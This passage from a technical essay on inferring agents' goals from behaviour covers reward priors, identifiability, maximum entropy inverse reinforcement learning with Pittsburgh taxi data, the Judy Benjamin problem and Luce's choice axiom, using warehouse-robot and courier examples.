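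The 1/3 therefore probably does not depend on knowledge the observer lacks. She knows that two of the three bays lie to the right and that the robot plans ahead. If there were nine bays behind the second junction, the probability of a left turn would be 1/10 under the i.i.d. prior. It would still be 1/2 under equal weight on policies, since 9 of the 18 policies begin with a left turn. Those nine differ only in what the robot would do at the second junction, which it never reaches if it turns left. If she counted routes instead of policies, she would also get 1/10.

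Another of Lazzati and Metelli's results supports this reading. If the floor plan is also unknown, and every way for actions to lead from state to state is equally probable, the box prior gives each deterministic policy the same weight on average. An observer who doesn't know which side the second junction is on gives a left turn a probability of 1/3 on one plan and 2/3 on the other, which averages to 1/2. If she learns that the first plan is the right one, she moves to 1/3. But Lazzati and Metelli prove that for agents that choose at random, the bias can persist after averaging.

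The difference affects some decisions. If clearing bay A in advance takes 40% as much work as it saves when the robot comes, the observer should clear it if the probability of the robot coming is 1/2, but not if it is 1/3.

### Reshaping the box

Lazzati and Metelli's remedy keeps a uniform prior over rewards but changes the set over which it is uniform. A simplified version for the robot uses three quantities in place of the three rewards:

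- w, the reward of the better bay beyond the second junction, from −1 to 1
- d₂, the margin by which that bay beats its neighbour, from 0 to 2
- d₁, the margin between that bay and bay A, in either direction, from 0 to 2

For the policy "right, then B", the rewards are B = w, C = w − d₂ and A = w − d₁. For the two policies that begin with a left turn, A is w + d₁ instead. Each policy now has a volume of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, so each has a probability of 1/4. The new set contains the old cube and extends further beyond it for the policies that had the smaller shares.

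Lazzati and Metelli bound the *value* of each state, which is the total reward the agent can expect from that state on, and the *advantage* of each action, which measures how far it falls short of the best action. Converting values and advantages back into rewards multiplies volumes by a factor that depends on the policy, so they adjust the bound on values to cancel that factor. With n states, m actions and bounds C₁ and C₂, every deterministic policy's set of rewards then has the same volume, (2C₁)ⁿ × C₂ⁿ⁽ᵐ⁻¹⁾. They construct similar sets for two kinds of agent that choose actions at random.

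The remedy has an odd effect on the observer's value estimates. The expected reward of each bay is 0 over the original cube. Over the reshaped set, it is still 0 for bay A but −1/2 each for B and C, because one of those two always loses at the second junction. Before the robot has moved, the observer therefore believes that it probably likes bay A more than the others, based only on the corridor layout.

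Suppose the owner now rebuilds the warehouse so that a left turn leads to B, while A and C lie behind the second junction. Under the reshaped prior, B is the best bay with probability 1/4, so the probability of a left turn is now 1/4, which is further from 1/2 than the original cube's 1/3. Lazzati and Metelli prove the general point with an agent that first chooses between rewards x and y and then, in a new environment, between x and z. With their bounds at C₁ = 1 and C₂ = 2, their formulas imply that x is greater than y with probability 1/2 but greater than z with probability only 1/3. This is because the smaller of x and y can be as low as −3, whereas z, which was not part of the first choice, stays above −1.

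She could reshape the prior again for the new plan, but then her opinion of what the robot wants would change whenever a builder moved a wall. Lazzati and Metelli accept that using a different prior for each environment may seem odd. They say they don't assume the agent's rewards really follow such a distribution, but use it as a mathematical tool for deciding what to do. That is a fair defence of a decision rule, but it means giving up the claim that the prior describes anyone's uncertainty about the robot's goals. Equal weight on policies would be more natural if the robot's programmers had written out its moves one by one and the reward function only summarized the result.

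### Rewards that no behaviour can tell apart

The choice of prior can still matter however long an observer watches the robot. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out what an observer could learn from unlimited data and find that many reward functions usually remain possible. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) face the same problem in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They describe their method as the first Bayesian one to learn from raw pixels, but it still combines a prior over rewards with a Boltzmann likelihood, as Ramachandran and Amir's did.

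Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state s, with zero for states where the task ends, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, the weight of a reward one step later relative to a reward now. This change is called *potential shaping*. The amount the robot gains on entering each state cancels when it leaves, so the total reward of every route from the same start changes by the same amount, −Φ(start). As Skalse and colleagues recall, Andrew Ng and two co-authors proved in 1999 that shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment. An observer who can't tell R from R′ can therefore choose equally good routes with either.

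A less harmless ambiguity appears when rewards attach to a state and an action, whatever state comes next. Consider a *soft-optimal* agent, which maximises its reward plus λ times the entropy of its choices. This is a version of the Boltzmann model for agents that plan ahead. If the agent takes action a in state s with probability π(a|s), and the action leads to s′ with probability p(s′|s, a), the rewards that explain its behaviour are exactly those of the form

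r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ Σ p(s′|s, a) V(s′)

where the sum runs over s′ and V can be any list of numbers, one per state. Lazzati and Metelli give this formula for tasks without an end. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, give the version for a fixed number of steps, with V set to zero after the last one. They illustrate the ambiguity with an agent that moves from A to B, which may like B or may dislike A.

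A simpler building shows how such ambiguity can do harm. Left leads to a loading bay and right to a charging bay, and the robot turns left in 88% of runs, or odds of e² to 1. With λ and γ set to 1, one reward function that fits this behavior is the bay reward, where V is 2 for the loading bay and 0 for the charging bay. The formula then gives both turns a reward of zero, and the robot turns left because the loading bay is worth more. Another is the turn reward, where V is 0 for both bays, so the left turn itself has a reward of 2 and the bays are worth nothing.

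They imply the same probability for every action, so the likelihoods cancel in Bayes' rule:

P(bay reward | data) / P(turn reward | data) = P(bay reward) / P(turn reward)

If one observer starts with odds of nine to one in favor of the bay reward and another starts with one to nine, neither will have changed their odds after watching a million runs. Starting the robot from other places in the building wouldn't help, because the two rewards produce the same behavior everywhere.

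Now the owner swaps the two bays. A robot with the bay reward would mostly turn right, and a robot with the turn reward would mostly turn left. In the old building, "turn left" and "arrive at the loading bay" were the same event. Rewarding the robot for arriving there, and subtracting the same amount when it leaves or the run ends, would be potential shaping, which would remain harmless after the swap. Rewarding the left turn had the same effect only because the turn led to the loading bay. The formula depends on the old building's layout because it contains that building's transition probabilities p.

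A single run after the swap would be informative. If the robot turned right, the odds in favour of the bay reward would rise by a factor of 7.4. Skalse and colleagues judge ambiguity by its effect on the intended use, and consider it tolerable if all the reward functions that fit the data lead to the same result there. An observer who only wants to predict the robot in the old building therefore does not need to choose between the two rewards.

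### Choosing among the rewards that remain

Suppose she has to program a replacement that serves the old robot's goal in the rebuilt warehouse, and she gets no trial run. The replacement can turn right to the loading bay or left to the charging bay. It can also turn left and take a ramp to the loading bay, with a time penalty of 0.8. Its loss is the reward from the best available route minus the reward it gets.

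| Route | Loss if the bay reward is true | Loss if the turn reward is true |
|---|---|---|
| Right, to the loading bay | 0 | 2 |
| Left, to the charging bay | 2 | 0 |
| Left, then the ramp to the loading bay | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Most methods choose one reward function that fits the data and act as if it were the true one. Lazzati and Metelli call this the "best-case" approach, since it works if the guess is right. Here it leads the planner to turn right or left and risk a loss of 2. In an earlier paper, *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025), Lazzati and Metelli object that nothing justifies the particular choice and that these methods don't estimate the loss it might cause.

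That paper recommends the route whose greatest possible loss is smallest, which is the ramp. The ramp's worst-case loss of 0.8 also measures how much the old runs left undecided for this particular task. Lazzati and Metelli adopt the rule because they assume no probability distribution over the rewards. Their later paper shows that when all the fitting rewards are considered, and not just these two, the worst loss can be infinite for every policy. It notes that the worst-case method therefore needs a bounded set such as the box, although nobody knows what bias that particular set introduces. The observer still has to choose the bounds of the box, even though the rule needs no weights inside it. The later paper adds that the method can be too cautious and is generally hard to compute.

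Average-case methods minimise the expected loss under a prior. If the bay reward has probability q, the expected loss is 2(1 − q) for turning right, 2q for turning left, and 0.8 for the ramp. She should send the replacement right if q is above 0.6, left if it is below 0.4, and over the ramp otherwise. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the calculation is simple even with infinitely many candidate reward functions. The expected total reward of a fixed policy is a weighted sum of the separate rewards, so the best policy on average is the one optimal for the average reward function. Lazzati and Metelli extend the result to new environments with added constraints. Bajgar and colleagues also consider a risk-averse criterion that averages only the worst outcomes and lies between the average case and the worst case.

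The average depends on the prior, and more runs in the old building do not reduce that dependence. After a very large number of them, three priors that each treat something evenly lead to three different routes (assuming a box wide enough to contain the relevant rewards):

| Prior | Average reward after the old runs | Best route |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform over a box, rewards for bays only | Loading bay worth 2 more than charging bay | Right |
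| Uniform over a box, separate rewards for bays and turns | Loading bay worth 1 more, left turn worth 1 more | Ramp |
| Lazzati and Metelli's prior for soft-optimal agents | Left turn worth 2 more, bays equal | Left |

In the second row, the data fix only the sum of the two differences, and the prior divides it equally because it treats bays and turns alike. In the third row, positive and negative values of V cancel, which leaves an average reward proportional to log π(a|s). A planner with that reward tends to repeat whatever the old agent did. In Lazzati and Metelli's grid simulations, where they reversed the effect of the four arrow actions, the resulting policies mostly tried to replay the demonstrated actions in the states the expert had visited. They report other researchers' earlier finding that the same reward can cause errors in new environments, and they defend it as the choice that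 minimises average error when no other information is available.

Among the rewards that fit, Shehab and colleagues choose those that change least often over time or those built from the fewest features. Neither criterion would separate the bay reward from the turn reward, since both rewards stay constant and need only one feature.

Most people would send the replacement right, because a firm that buys a warehouse robot wants it to reach the loading bay and does not care which way it turns. The first prior gives the same answer because it lets rewards depend only on states, not because it is uniform. This restriction rules out a reward for turning before the robot has made any runs. Ramachandran and Amir adopted it because inverse reinforcement learning problems usually contain little information about the value of actions, and they wanted to avoid overfitting.

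## Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and the choice of constraints

The replacement robot turned right because the observer's list of possible rewards included bays but not turns. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, the best-known method for inferring rewards from behaviour, starts from a similar list. Ziebart and colleagues developed it to model how taxi drivers choose routes, and they had to decide beforehand which properties of a road a driver might care about. Each property became a constraint, which supplied one component of the reward.

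### From GPS traces to reward weights

Ziebart and colleagues used GPS traces from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles over twelve weeks. They split the traces into about 13,000 trips and discarded the roughly 30% that were too short, too circular or too noisy. They fitted the model to a fifth of the remaining trips, about 1,850, and kept the other 7,403 for testing.

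They assumed that a driver heading for a destination balances time, safety, stress, fuel, maintenance and other costs. Road maps don't record stress, so they described each route by 22 counts instead. These are the miles on each type of road, in each speed category and on roads with each number of lanes, plus the number of times the driver goes straight or turns left, right, hard left or hard right.

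Write f(ζ) for the list of counts of route ζ, and F for the average list over the observed trips. *Feature matching* is the requirement that the model's averages equal the drivers' averages:

Σ P(ζ) f(ζ) = F

Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng had shown in 2004 why it makes sense to match the drivers' feature averages. If a route's reward is a weighted sum of its features, θ·f(ζ), the expected reward of any distribution P over routes is θ·Σ P(ζ) f(ζ). A distribution that matches the drivers' feature averages therefore has an expected reward equal to the drivers' average reward, whatever their true weights are, so an imitator doesn't need to know the weights.

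Many distributions match the averages. The one with the greatest entropy has the same exponential form as the courier's, with 22 multipliers in place of one:

P(ζ) = exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z(θ)

Z sums over the routes between the same two points. The average log probability of the observed trips has slope F − Σ P(ζ) f(ζ) in θ. A computer can therefore start from a guess for θ and raise the weight of any feature the drivers use more than the model predicts, until the averages match.

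The reward weights θ are thus the multipliers on the constraints. Suppose three routes to the station differ only in having no, one or two hard left turns, and drivers average half a hard left per trip. The equation is the courier's in reverse, so the routes get probabilities of 0.616, 0.268 and 0.116, and the multiplier is −0.834. In the courier's case, a multiplier of that size summarised what an observer knew about past trips, but here it represents how much a driver dislikes a hard left. That interpretation comes from the assumption that drivers actually choose routes with probabilities exponential in their reward, not from the mathematics.

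The size of a multiplier also depends on both how much drivers care about a feature and how consistently they choose. Ratios between multipliers remove the effect of consistency, and Ziebart and colleagues convert the multipliers into seconds, with interstate driving fixed at 65 miles per hour. On that scale, each additional road segment counts as an extra 1.4 seconds, whatever its other features.

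### How well the model predicts

For each test trip, the model received the true origin and destination and had to predict the route.

| Method | Share of distance predicted | Trips at least 90% predicted | Average log probability of the real route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route by road speed | 72.4% | 43.1% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% | – |
| Action-based model | 77.3% | 50.4% | −7.91 |
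| Cheapest route under the action-based weights | 77.7% | 50.8% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% | −6.85 |

Maximum margin planning chooses weights that make the observed routes score better than the alternatives by a clear margin, and it has trouble when drivers make mistakes. The action-based model applies the Boltzmann likelihood that Ramachandran and Amir use to one junction at a time. Maximum entropy did significantly better than all of them, though a rule that used no data about drivers and always chose the fastest road already predicted 72% of the distance correctly. The advantage is clearest in the last column. If the logarithms are natural, a difference of 1.06 means the maximum entropy model typically gave the real route almost three times the probability.

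Ziebart and colleagues attribute the difference between the two probabilistic models to what they call *label bias*. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B. One branches off at the first junction, and the other two separate later. Maximum entropy over routes gives each 1/3. A model that divides probability at each junction gives 1/2 to the route that branches off early and 1/4 to each of the others. Its figures for the drive back are different. But counting whole routes can give too much total probability to a group of near-duplicates, such as the similar paths a walker could take around an obstacle.

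None of this tests a prior over goals, because the destination was known. When Ziebart and colleagues did treat the destination as unknown, they used Bayes' rule. For a driver who has come from A to B,

P(destination | path so far) ∝ P(destination) × Z(B → destination) / Z(A → destination)

Each Z sums exp(θ·f) over the routes between two points, so the fraction is larger for destinations that the driver has been approaching efficiently. They based the prior, P(destination), on the training trips rather than on maximum entropy, and suggested improving it with information such as the time of day. In their illustration, a taxi drives west, which makes three eastern destinations improbable, and the prior mostly determines how the remaining probability is divided between the two western ones. So even in the method's original application, the prior over goals came from data on the same drivers.

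### A motive without a feature

A motive that no feature represents has no multiplier, so no amount of data can give it a weight. Two routes with the same 22 feature counts get the same probability, even if every driver takes the one that passes a coffee stand.

When a model omits a motive, it can also attribute that motive's effect to a feature that happens to accompany it. Suppose two routes differ by one mile of interstate, and 88% of drivers take the interstate route because it has a coffee stand. The odds are about e² to 1, so the model gives a mile of interstate a weight of 2. For a similar pair of routes across town with no coffee stand, the model still predicts that 88% will take the interstate, although drivers who care only about coffee would choose at random. This is the same mistake as confusing a reward for turning left with a reward for reaching the loading bay.

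Ziebart and colleagues mention some preferences their features could not express, such as avoiding one particular road only at rush hour, or a steep road in winter, and they planned to add features for these. That is reasonable, but it shows that assumptions about drivers' intentions enter through the choice of features. Whoever chooses the 22 features decides what a driver could want before maximum entropy is applied.

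### When the outcome is partly luck

On the Pittsburgh road map, a driver who turns left always ends up on the road to the left. Many actions have less certain results, and for those it is wrong to maximise the entropy of whole routes.

Suppose a driver can take the main road, with a reward of 0, or a drawbridge. The bridge route is worth 3 if the bridge is down and −5 if it is up, and each happens half the time. The driver can't see the bridge before committing to it, so its expected reward is −1. The 2008 method handles randomness with an approximation that weights each path by exp(reward) times the probability of the chance events along it:

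- Main road: e⁰ = 1
- Bridge, and it is down: 0.5 × e³ ≈ 10.04
- Bridge, and it is up: 0.5 × e⁻⁵ ≈ 0.003

The driver therefore takes the bridge with probability 0.91, even though doing so is worse on average. The model also implies that the bridge is down on 99.97% of the trips that use it, as if the driver could choose its position.

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, corrected this. They maximise the uncertainty of each action given only what the agent has seen by then:

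H(A₁ | S₁) + H(A₂ | S₁, S₂, A₁) + …

Here S₁, S₂ and so on are the successive states and A₁, A₂ and so on are the actions. Later states can't influence earlier actions, so they don't appear in the earlier terms. The solution works backwards from the last step:

Q(s, a) = θ·f(s, a) + Σ p(s′|s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a), summed over the actions a

P(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

The first line takes the ordinary expected value over what might happen next. The older method uses log Σ p(s′|s, a) exp V(s′) instead, which favours lucky outcomes. In the drawbridge example, the new method gives the bridge a weight of e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37 against 1 for the alternative, so the driver takes the bridge with probability 0.27. The two methods agree when each action has only one possible outcome.

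The error affects inferences about goals as well as predictions. Suppose drivers actually take the bridge on 27% of trips and the feature list counts bridge crossings. The older method can fit those trips only by giving a crossing a weight of about −3.3. An observer would mistake the drivers' dislike of waiting for a dislike of bridges.

Ziebart and colleagues also prove that the causal version has the smallest worst-case loss of any predictor that is given the feature averages and receives each state only as it arises. Loss here is the negative log of the probability the predictor assigned to what the agent does. The older method lacks this guarantee when outcomes are random. In simulations with three agents chasing and avoiding one another on a grid, the causal version consistently predicted their moves better than the older one.

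Another simulation involved a mechanic repairing a car that won't start. The features of each test or replacement were its cost to the owner, its profit for the mechanic and the time it took. Ziebart and colleagues note that a busy mechanic might minimise time and a less ethical one might maximise profit. The model predicted repairs better than simple counts of past behaviour did, even with a tenth of the training data. But it could represent greed only because profit was one of the features. An observer who recorded only cost and time might have concluded that a greedy mechanic valued high costs to the owner for their own sake.

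Researchers still use this behaviour model. The soft-optimal agent in the warehouse follows the same recursion, apart from the discount factor and the weight on entropy. Shehab and colleagues (2025), Lazzati and Metelli (2025), and Wantlin and colleagues (2026) mostly change how an observer represents the possible rewards or chooses among them.

### Averages from a handful of trips

Feature matching treats an average over past trips as the expected value for the next one. The observer of the courier did the same when she took 2.5 km, his average so far, as the expected length of his next trip. Uffink (1996), in *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle*, objects that the principle needs constraints on probabilities, but people usually have data, so they need a rule for turning data into constraints. The usual *constraint rule* equates expected values with sample averages, but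 Uffink points out that other rules are possible and lead to very different probabilities. He also finds Jaynes's argument for the usual rule unsatisfactory.

The physicist Ariel Caticha (2012), in *Entropic Inference*, locates the fault although he defends maximum entropy in general. Suppose the observer knows that the exponential form is right but not the value of λ. She starts with a prior p(λ) and updates it on n trips. At the most probable value of λ,

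expected value = sample average + (1/n) × d log p(λ)/dλ

Jaynes's argument left out the last term. This term vanishes as n grows, so it probably made little difference with 1,850 taxi trips, but it can matter with few. Suppose the courier's 2.5 km is an average over four trips and the observer's prior for λ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The last term is then −λ/4, and solving the equation gives λ ≈ 0.57. The expected trip is 2.36 km, and the probability of the farthest shop falls from 0.616 to 0.529. A €6 walk to that shop for a possible €10 gain was barely worth making before, but now loses €0.71 on average. With 400 trips, the correction would shorten the expected trip by only about 2 metres.

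The average also leaves out much of what the observer knows. *The Art of Probability Assignment* (2012) objects that using only the mean of repeated measurements violates the principle's own instruction to use all available information, since the measurements also reveal a variance. Four trips of 3, 3, 2 and 2 km average 2.5 km, and so do trips of 3, 3, 3 and 1 km, but the average squared distances are 6.5 and 7 km². If she adds the average square as a constraint, only one distribution over the three shops remains possible in each case, and it reproduces the sample. After trips of 3, 3, 2 and 2 km, this would lower the nearest shop's probability from 0.116 to 0, though four trips are no reason to rule it out. The principle does not determine how many averages she should use.

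Softening the constraints helps with the uncertainty in each average. *Generalized Maximum Entropy* (2005) rejects both treating the averages as exact and adding their variances as extra constraints. It argues that the laws of probability require carrying the uncertainty through the calculation. Ziebart and colleagues' penalty on large weights is a step in this direction, but it doesn't determine which averages belong in the calculation. Caticha holds that someone who has only data, and no reason to think one function of the data matters more than another, has no constraint to impose and gets no answer from the method.

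### A probability that can only go down

The physicists and philosophers Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony published a deeper objection in 1971, which Friedman (1973) restates in *Replies to Tribus and Motroni and to Gage and Hestenes*. It concerns what happens before the observer learns the average. Knowing only that there are three shops, she gives each a probability of 1/3. When she learns that the expected trip is F km, maximum entropy gives the middle shop

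x / (1 + x + x²) = 1 / (1 + x + 1/x)

where x = exp(λ) depends on F. Since x + 1/x is never less than 2, this probability is never more than 1/3, and it equals 1/3 only when F is exactly 2 km. For 2.5 km it is 0.268.

Someone who updates by Bayes' rule can't be in this position. Her current probability must equal the average of the probabilities she might have after the news, weighted by how likely she thinks each piece of news is. If none of those probabilities exceeds 1/3, their average can be 1/3 only if they are all 1/3. So before learning anything about the courier's trips, she would have to be certain that the expected trip is 2 km.

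Shimony (1973), in *Comment on the Interpretation of Inductive Probabilities*, proves that the middle shop needn't be exactly at the mean. For any list of distances, the average posterior of a shop at distance E is a mixture of curves of the form exp(λE)/Z(λ). Unless all the weight is on λ = 0, this mixture is strictly convex in E, so it can't take the same value at three different distances. But the equal prior requires the same value for every shop.

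Another physicist, Art Hobson, had accepted the certainty as reasonable, provided that the initial information doesn't link one trial to another. Shimony replied with the example of a die, whose centre of mass must be somewhere inside it. Nearly every position would make some faces come up more often than others. Someone who is certain that the average throw will be 3.5 gives all those positions a probability of zero, which is strange if they are trying to express ignorance. The courier's observer would likewise have to rule out any habit that makes his trips longer or shorter than 2 km on average.

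Tribus and Motroni, in *Comments on the Paper "Jaynes's Maximum Entropy Prescription and Probability Theory"*, replied that "the expected value is at the midpoint" and "I have no reason to prefer any value" give the same distribution because they mean the same thing. Friedman answered that they are equivalent only for someone who already accepts maximum entropy, since the first gives information about an average and the second reports having none. His complaint was also that the probability of the middle value can go down but never up, not that the two statements give the same result.

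Caticha has a better answer, which distinguishes two observers. The first knows that the average distance is the quantity that matters but doesn't know its value. That is substantial knowledge, so she shouldn't give each shop 1/3. If she spreads her probability evenly over expected trips from 1 to 3 km, the middle shop gets only 0.236 on average, and this doesn't conflict with Bayes' rule. The second observer knows nothing, not even that distance matters. She could relabel the shops 2, 3 and 1, and the same reasoning would then count against the nearest shop. Caticha concludes that she should impose no constraint and keep the equal prior.

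This removes the contradiction but creates a difficulty when the unknown is a goal. Physics can identify average energy as the relevant quantity for a gas in equilibrium, but the relevant quantities for an agent are whatever it cares about, so an observer needs to know part of the answer before she can set up the problem. Axioms such as Shore and Johnson's govern how she uses a constraint once she has it, but they don't help her find one.

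The observer could also treat the average as ordinary evidence. *Maximum Entropy and Bayesian Conditioning Under Extended Space* (2025) explains that the conflict arises when the new information is not an event in the original list of outcomes. "His trips average 2.5 km" becomes an event once she lists the courier's possible habits instead of just the shops. Suppose she starts by treating every way of dividing his trips among the three shops as equally probable, then learns his exact long-run average.

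| Long-run average | Maximum entropy | Bayesian conditioning on habits |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 km | 0.116, 0.268, 0.616 | 0.125, 0.250, 0.625 |
| 2 km | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.250, 0.500, 0.250 |

At 2.5 km, few decisions would depend on the difference. At 2 km, the news leaves the maximum entropy distribution unchanged, while conditioning raises the middle shop's probability from 1/3 to 1/2. The Bayesian figures depend on the prior over habits, so using them brings back the question of where a prior should come from. But they do let the middle shop's probability rise. Uffink, too, finds that whether maximum entropy and Bayesian conditioning conflict depends crucially on the choice of constraint rule. Gaifman and Vasudevan (2012), in *Deceptive updating and minimal information methods*, offer an interpretation of Jaynes on which his own use of the principle avoids the incoherence.

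### News about one class of goals

Some defenders use maximum entropy to revise probabilities as well as to assign them. The observer takes her current probabilities as the base measure and, among the distributions that satisfy the new constraint, adopts the one with the greatest relative entropy. When the constraint makes a statement certain, this gives the same result as Bayesian conditioning.

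Van Fraassen (1981), in *A Problem for Relative Information Minimizers in Probability Kinematics*, had been sympathetic to this rule until he tried it on a different kind of news, a conditional probability. In his example, taken from the film *Private Benjamin*, a soldier named Judy Benjamin is lost during war games and thinks she is equally likely to be in friendly or enemy territory. Her headquarters radios that if she is in enemy territory, the probability is 3/4 that she is near the enemy's headquarters. The rule then makes her more confident that she is in friendly territory.

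The same thing happens with goals. An observer sees an empty taxi drive past and thinks it is equally likely to be on duty or off duty. If it is on duty, she thinks it is equally likely to be collecting someone from the station or the airport. She therefore assigns probabilities of 1/4 to the station, 1/4 to the airport and 1/2 to being off duty. The dispatcher then tells her, "I don't know whether that driver is on duty, but if so, the airport is three times as likely as the station."

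Following van Fraassen, write the constraint as a fixed average. Let g be 0 for the station, 1 for the airport and 3/4 for off duty. The news then says that the average of g is 3/4, whatever the probability of being off duty. The exponential form gives

station : airport : off duty = 1/4 : (1/4)eᵐ : (1/2)e^(3m/4)

where m is the multiplier. The airport must be three times as likely as the station, so eᵐ = 3, and the proportions are 1 : 3 : 4.559. The probability that the driver is on duty is 4/8.559, or 0.467. It was 1/2 before the dispatcher spoke.

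The fall comes from how relative entropy adds up. If c is the new probability of being on duty, the departure from the old distribution is

c log 2c + (1 − c) log 2(1 − c) + 0.131c

The last term comes from the uneven split between station and airport. It is weighted by c, the probability that the driver is on duty, so lowering c makes it smaller. The total is smallest when the odds of being on duty are e^(−0.131) ≈ 0.877 to 1.

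If the dispatcher had said instead that the station was three times as likely as the airport, the probability that the driver is on duty would still be 0.467. An observer who expects one of these two messages knows she will end up at 0.467, so under Bayes' rule that should already be her probability. This is Friedman and Shimony's difficulty again. Any news that the split is uneven lowers the probability, and nothing she could learn about the split would raise it. If hailing this taxi costs €0.48 in lost time and gains €1 when the driver is on duty, she would hail it before speaking to the dispatcher but not afterwards.

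The philosopher Peter Williams defended the result in correspondence with van Fraassen. As the dispatcher's ratio becomes more extreme, the probability of being on duty falls towards 1/3. Bayes' rule gives the same figure when the observer learns that the taxi isn't going to the station, since only the airport (1/4) and off duty (1/2) remain. If the probability of being on duty changes continuously with the ratio, it must start to fall before the limit. Van Fraassen thought this might be the beginning of a justification. But the argument depends on how the observer interprets the extreme case. If the dispatcher has simply moved every station job to the airport, then an on-duty driver is certainly going to the airport, but the chance of being on duty is still 1/2.

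Lukits (2014), in *The principle of maximum entropy*, also supports the maximum entropy answer and argues that its opponents misapply assumptions of independence. McCutcheon (2019), in *Vasudevan on Judy Benjamin*, describes another defence, from Anubav Vasudevan's *Entropy and Insufficient Reason* (2020). On this account, the rule expresses a kind of charity towards the informant, because the listener assumes that the informant has left out nothing relevant.

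On the opposing side, Douven and Romeijn argue in *A new resolution of the Judy Benjamin problem* that the case can be handled by Jeffrey's rule, which gives new probabilities to a set of alternatives and keeps the proportions within each one. As McCutcheon reports, they also favour measuring the distance between the old and new distributions in the opposite direction. For the taxi, that gives 1/8 for the station, 3/8 for the airport and 1/2 for off duty. So a preference for changing one's mind as little as possible doesn't decide between 0.467 and 0.5, because the answer depends on how one measures change.

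Supporters of maximum entropy can also reach 0.5 by replying that the observer misdescribed the constraint. If she believes the dispatcher's remark has no bearing on whether the driver is on duty, she should add the condition that the probability of the driver being on duty stays at 1/2. The reply is correct, and it fits Jaynes's advice to look for a missing constraint when a result seems wrong. But the added condition contains the answer she was trying to work out, and she has to get it from her own judgement of the remark.

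That judgement depends on when dispatchers make such remarks. If this dispatcher would say the same about any driver, on duty or not, conditioning on the remark leaves the probability at 1/2. If the dispatcher is twice as likely to say it about a driver who is on duty, perhaps because that driver's jobs are on the screen, the probability rises to 2/3. It falls to 0.467 only if the remark is about 12% less likely when the driver is on duty.

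## Walkers choosing left or right around an obstacle

The Pittsburgh model assigns probability to each route separately, so a group of near-identical routes together gets several times the probability of one. Suppose a walker can get round an obstacle by one path on the left or an equally good one on the right. The Boltzmann model gives each a probability of 1/2. If we add two more equally good paths on the right that differ from the existing one by only a step or two, each of the four paths gets 1/4, so the probability of going left halves. With n such paths on the right, the probability of going left is 1/(n + 1), although neither the walker's goal nor the left path has changed.

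### Luce's axiom and the two buses

The Boltzmann model behaves this way because it obeys a rule that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. *Luce's choice axiom* holds that the odds between two options don't depend on what else is on offer. Each option o then has a positive value v(o), and

P(o) = v(o) / Σ v(o′)

where the sum runs over the options available. Setting v equal to the exponential of the reward gives the Boltzmann model, which economists call the *logit*. The odds of the left path against the original right path are one to one before the new paths appear, so they must be one to one afterwards.

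The economist Gerard Debreu objected to Luce's rule in a 1960 review of Luce's book. In the best-known version of the objection, a commuter is equally likely to take a red bus or a train, and then a blue bus starts running on the same route. Luce's rule gives each of the three a probability of 1/3. More plausibly, the commuter still takes the train half the time and divides the other half between the buses. Debreu's own example, as Blavatskyy (2024) notes in *Debreu's choice model*, involved a Debussy quartet and a Beethoven symphony under two different conductors. Adding a synonym can have the same effect. In *RLHF and IIA* (2023), the options are guesses at someone's favourite pet, and adding "feline" to "dog" and "cat" lowers the probability of "dog" from 1/2 to 1/3.

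Counting every option is sometimes right. *Probabilities of choices among very similar objects* (Becker, DeGroot and Marschak, 1963) describes a tray with one cup of tea and two cups of coffee. Someone who prefers tea will presumably still take the tea, but someone who chose at random would get coffee twice as often. The Boltzmann model is also exactly right for a walker who always takes the path that looks best, if each path's appeal varies independently from day to day according to a Gumbel distribution. The right side then has three chances to look best. But nearly identical paths share most of what makes them appealing on a given day, such as shade or a dry surface, so three of them have little more chance than one of looking best.

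Maximum entropy gives no basis for choosing between these cases, because they differ only in the base measure. The Boltzmann model gives every path a weight of 1. Weights of 1 for the left path and 1/3 for each right path would restore the probability of 1/2 for each side, and the result would still be a maximum entropy distribution.

Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014), in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, propose an *attribute rule* that produces such weights. The chooser first picks an attribute, with a probability proportional to its value, and then picks one of the options that have it. If the walker's attributes are "left" and "right", the number of paths on the right doesn't affect the probability of going right. Gul and colleagues stress that attributes belong to the chooser, not the objects, so a commuter who cares about colour won't treat a red bus and a blue bus as duplicates.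 This makes it harder to infer a walker's goal, because the observer must know something about what the walker cares about before she can tell which paths are duplicates. Gul and colleagues derive the attributes from choices, but this requires observing choices from many different sets of options.

### What people did

Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, tested whether people behave as the Boltzmann model predicts. They recruited 80 people online and excluded 3 who failed an attention check. Each participant saw one grid with an obstacle in the middle and chose a path from start to goal. The control grid, shown to 40 people, had one good path on each side of the obstacle, and the two were mirror images. The experimental grid, shown to the other 37, had two more good paths on the right, with the same length and number of turns.

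The control trial measured any preference people had for one side. Of its 40 participants, 47.5% went left, so the odds of left against right were 0.905 to 1. The Boltzmann model applies those odds to each right path separately, so with three right paths it predicts that 0.905/(0.905 + 3), or 23%, of people will go left. Bobu and colleagues' alternative divides the weight of each right path by three, so its prediction stays at 47.5%.

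| | Share going left |
|---|---|
| Control trial | 47.5% |
| Experimental trial, Boltzmann prediction | 23% |
| Experimental trial, similarity-weighted prediction | 47.5% |
| Experimental trial, observed | 41% |

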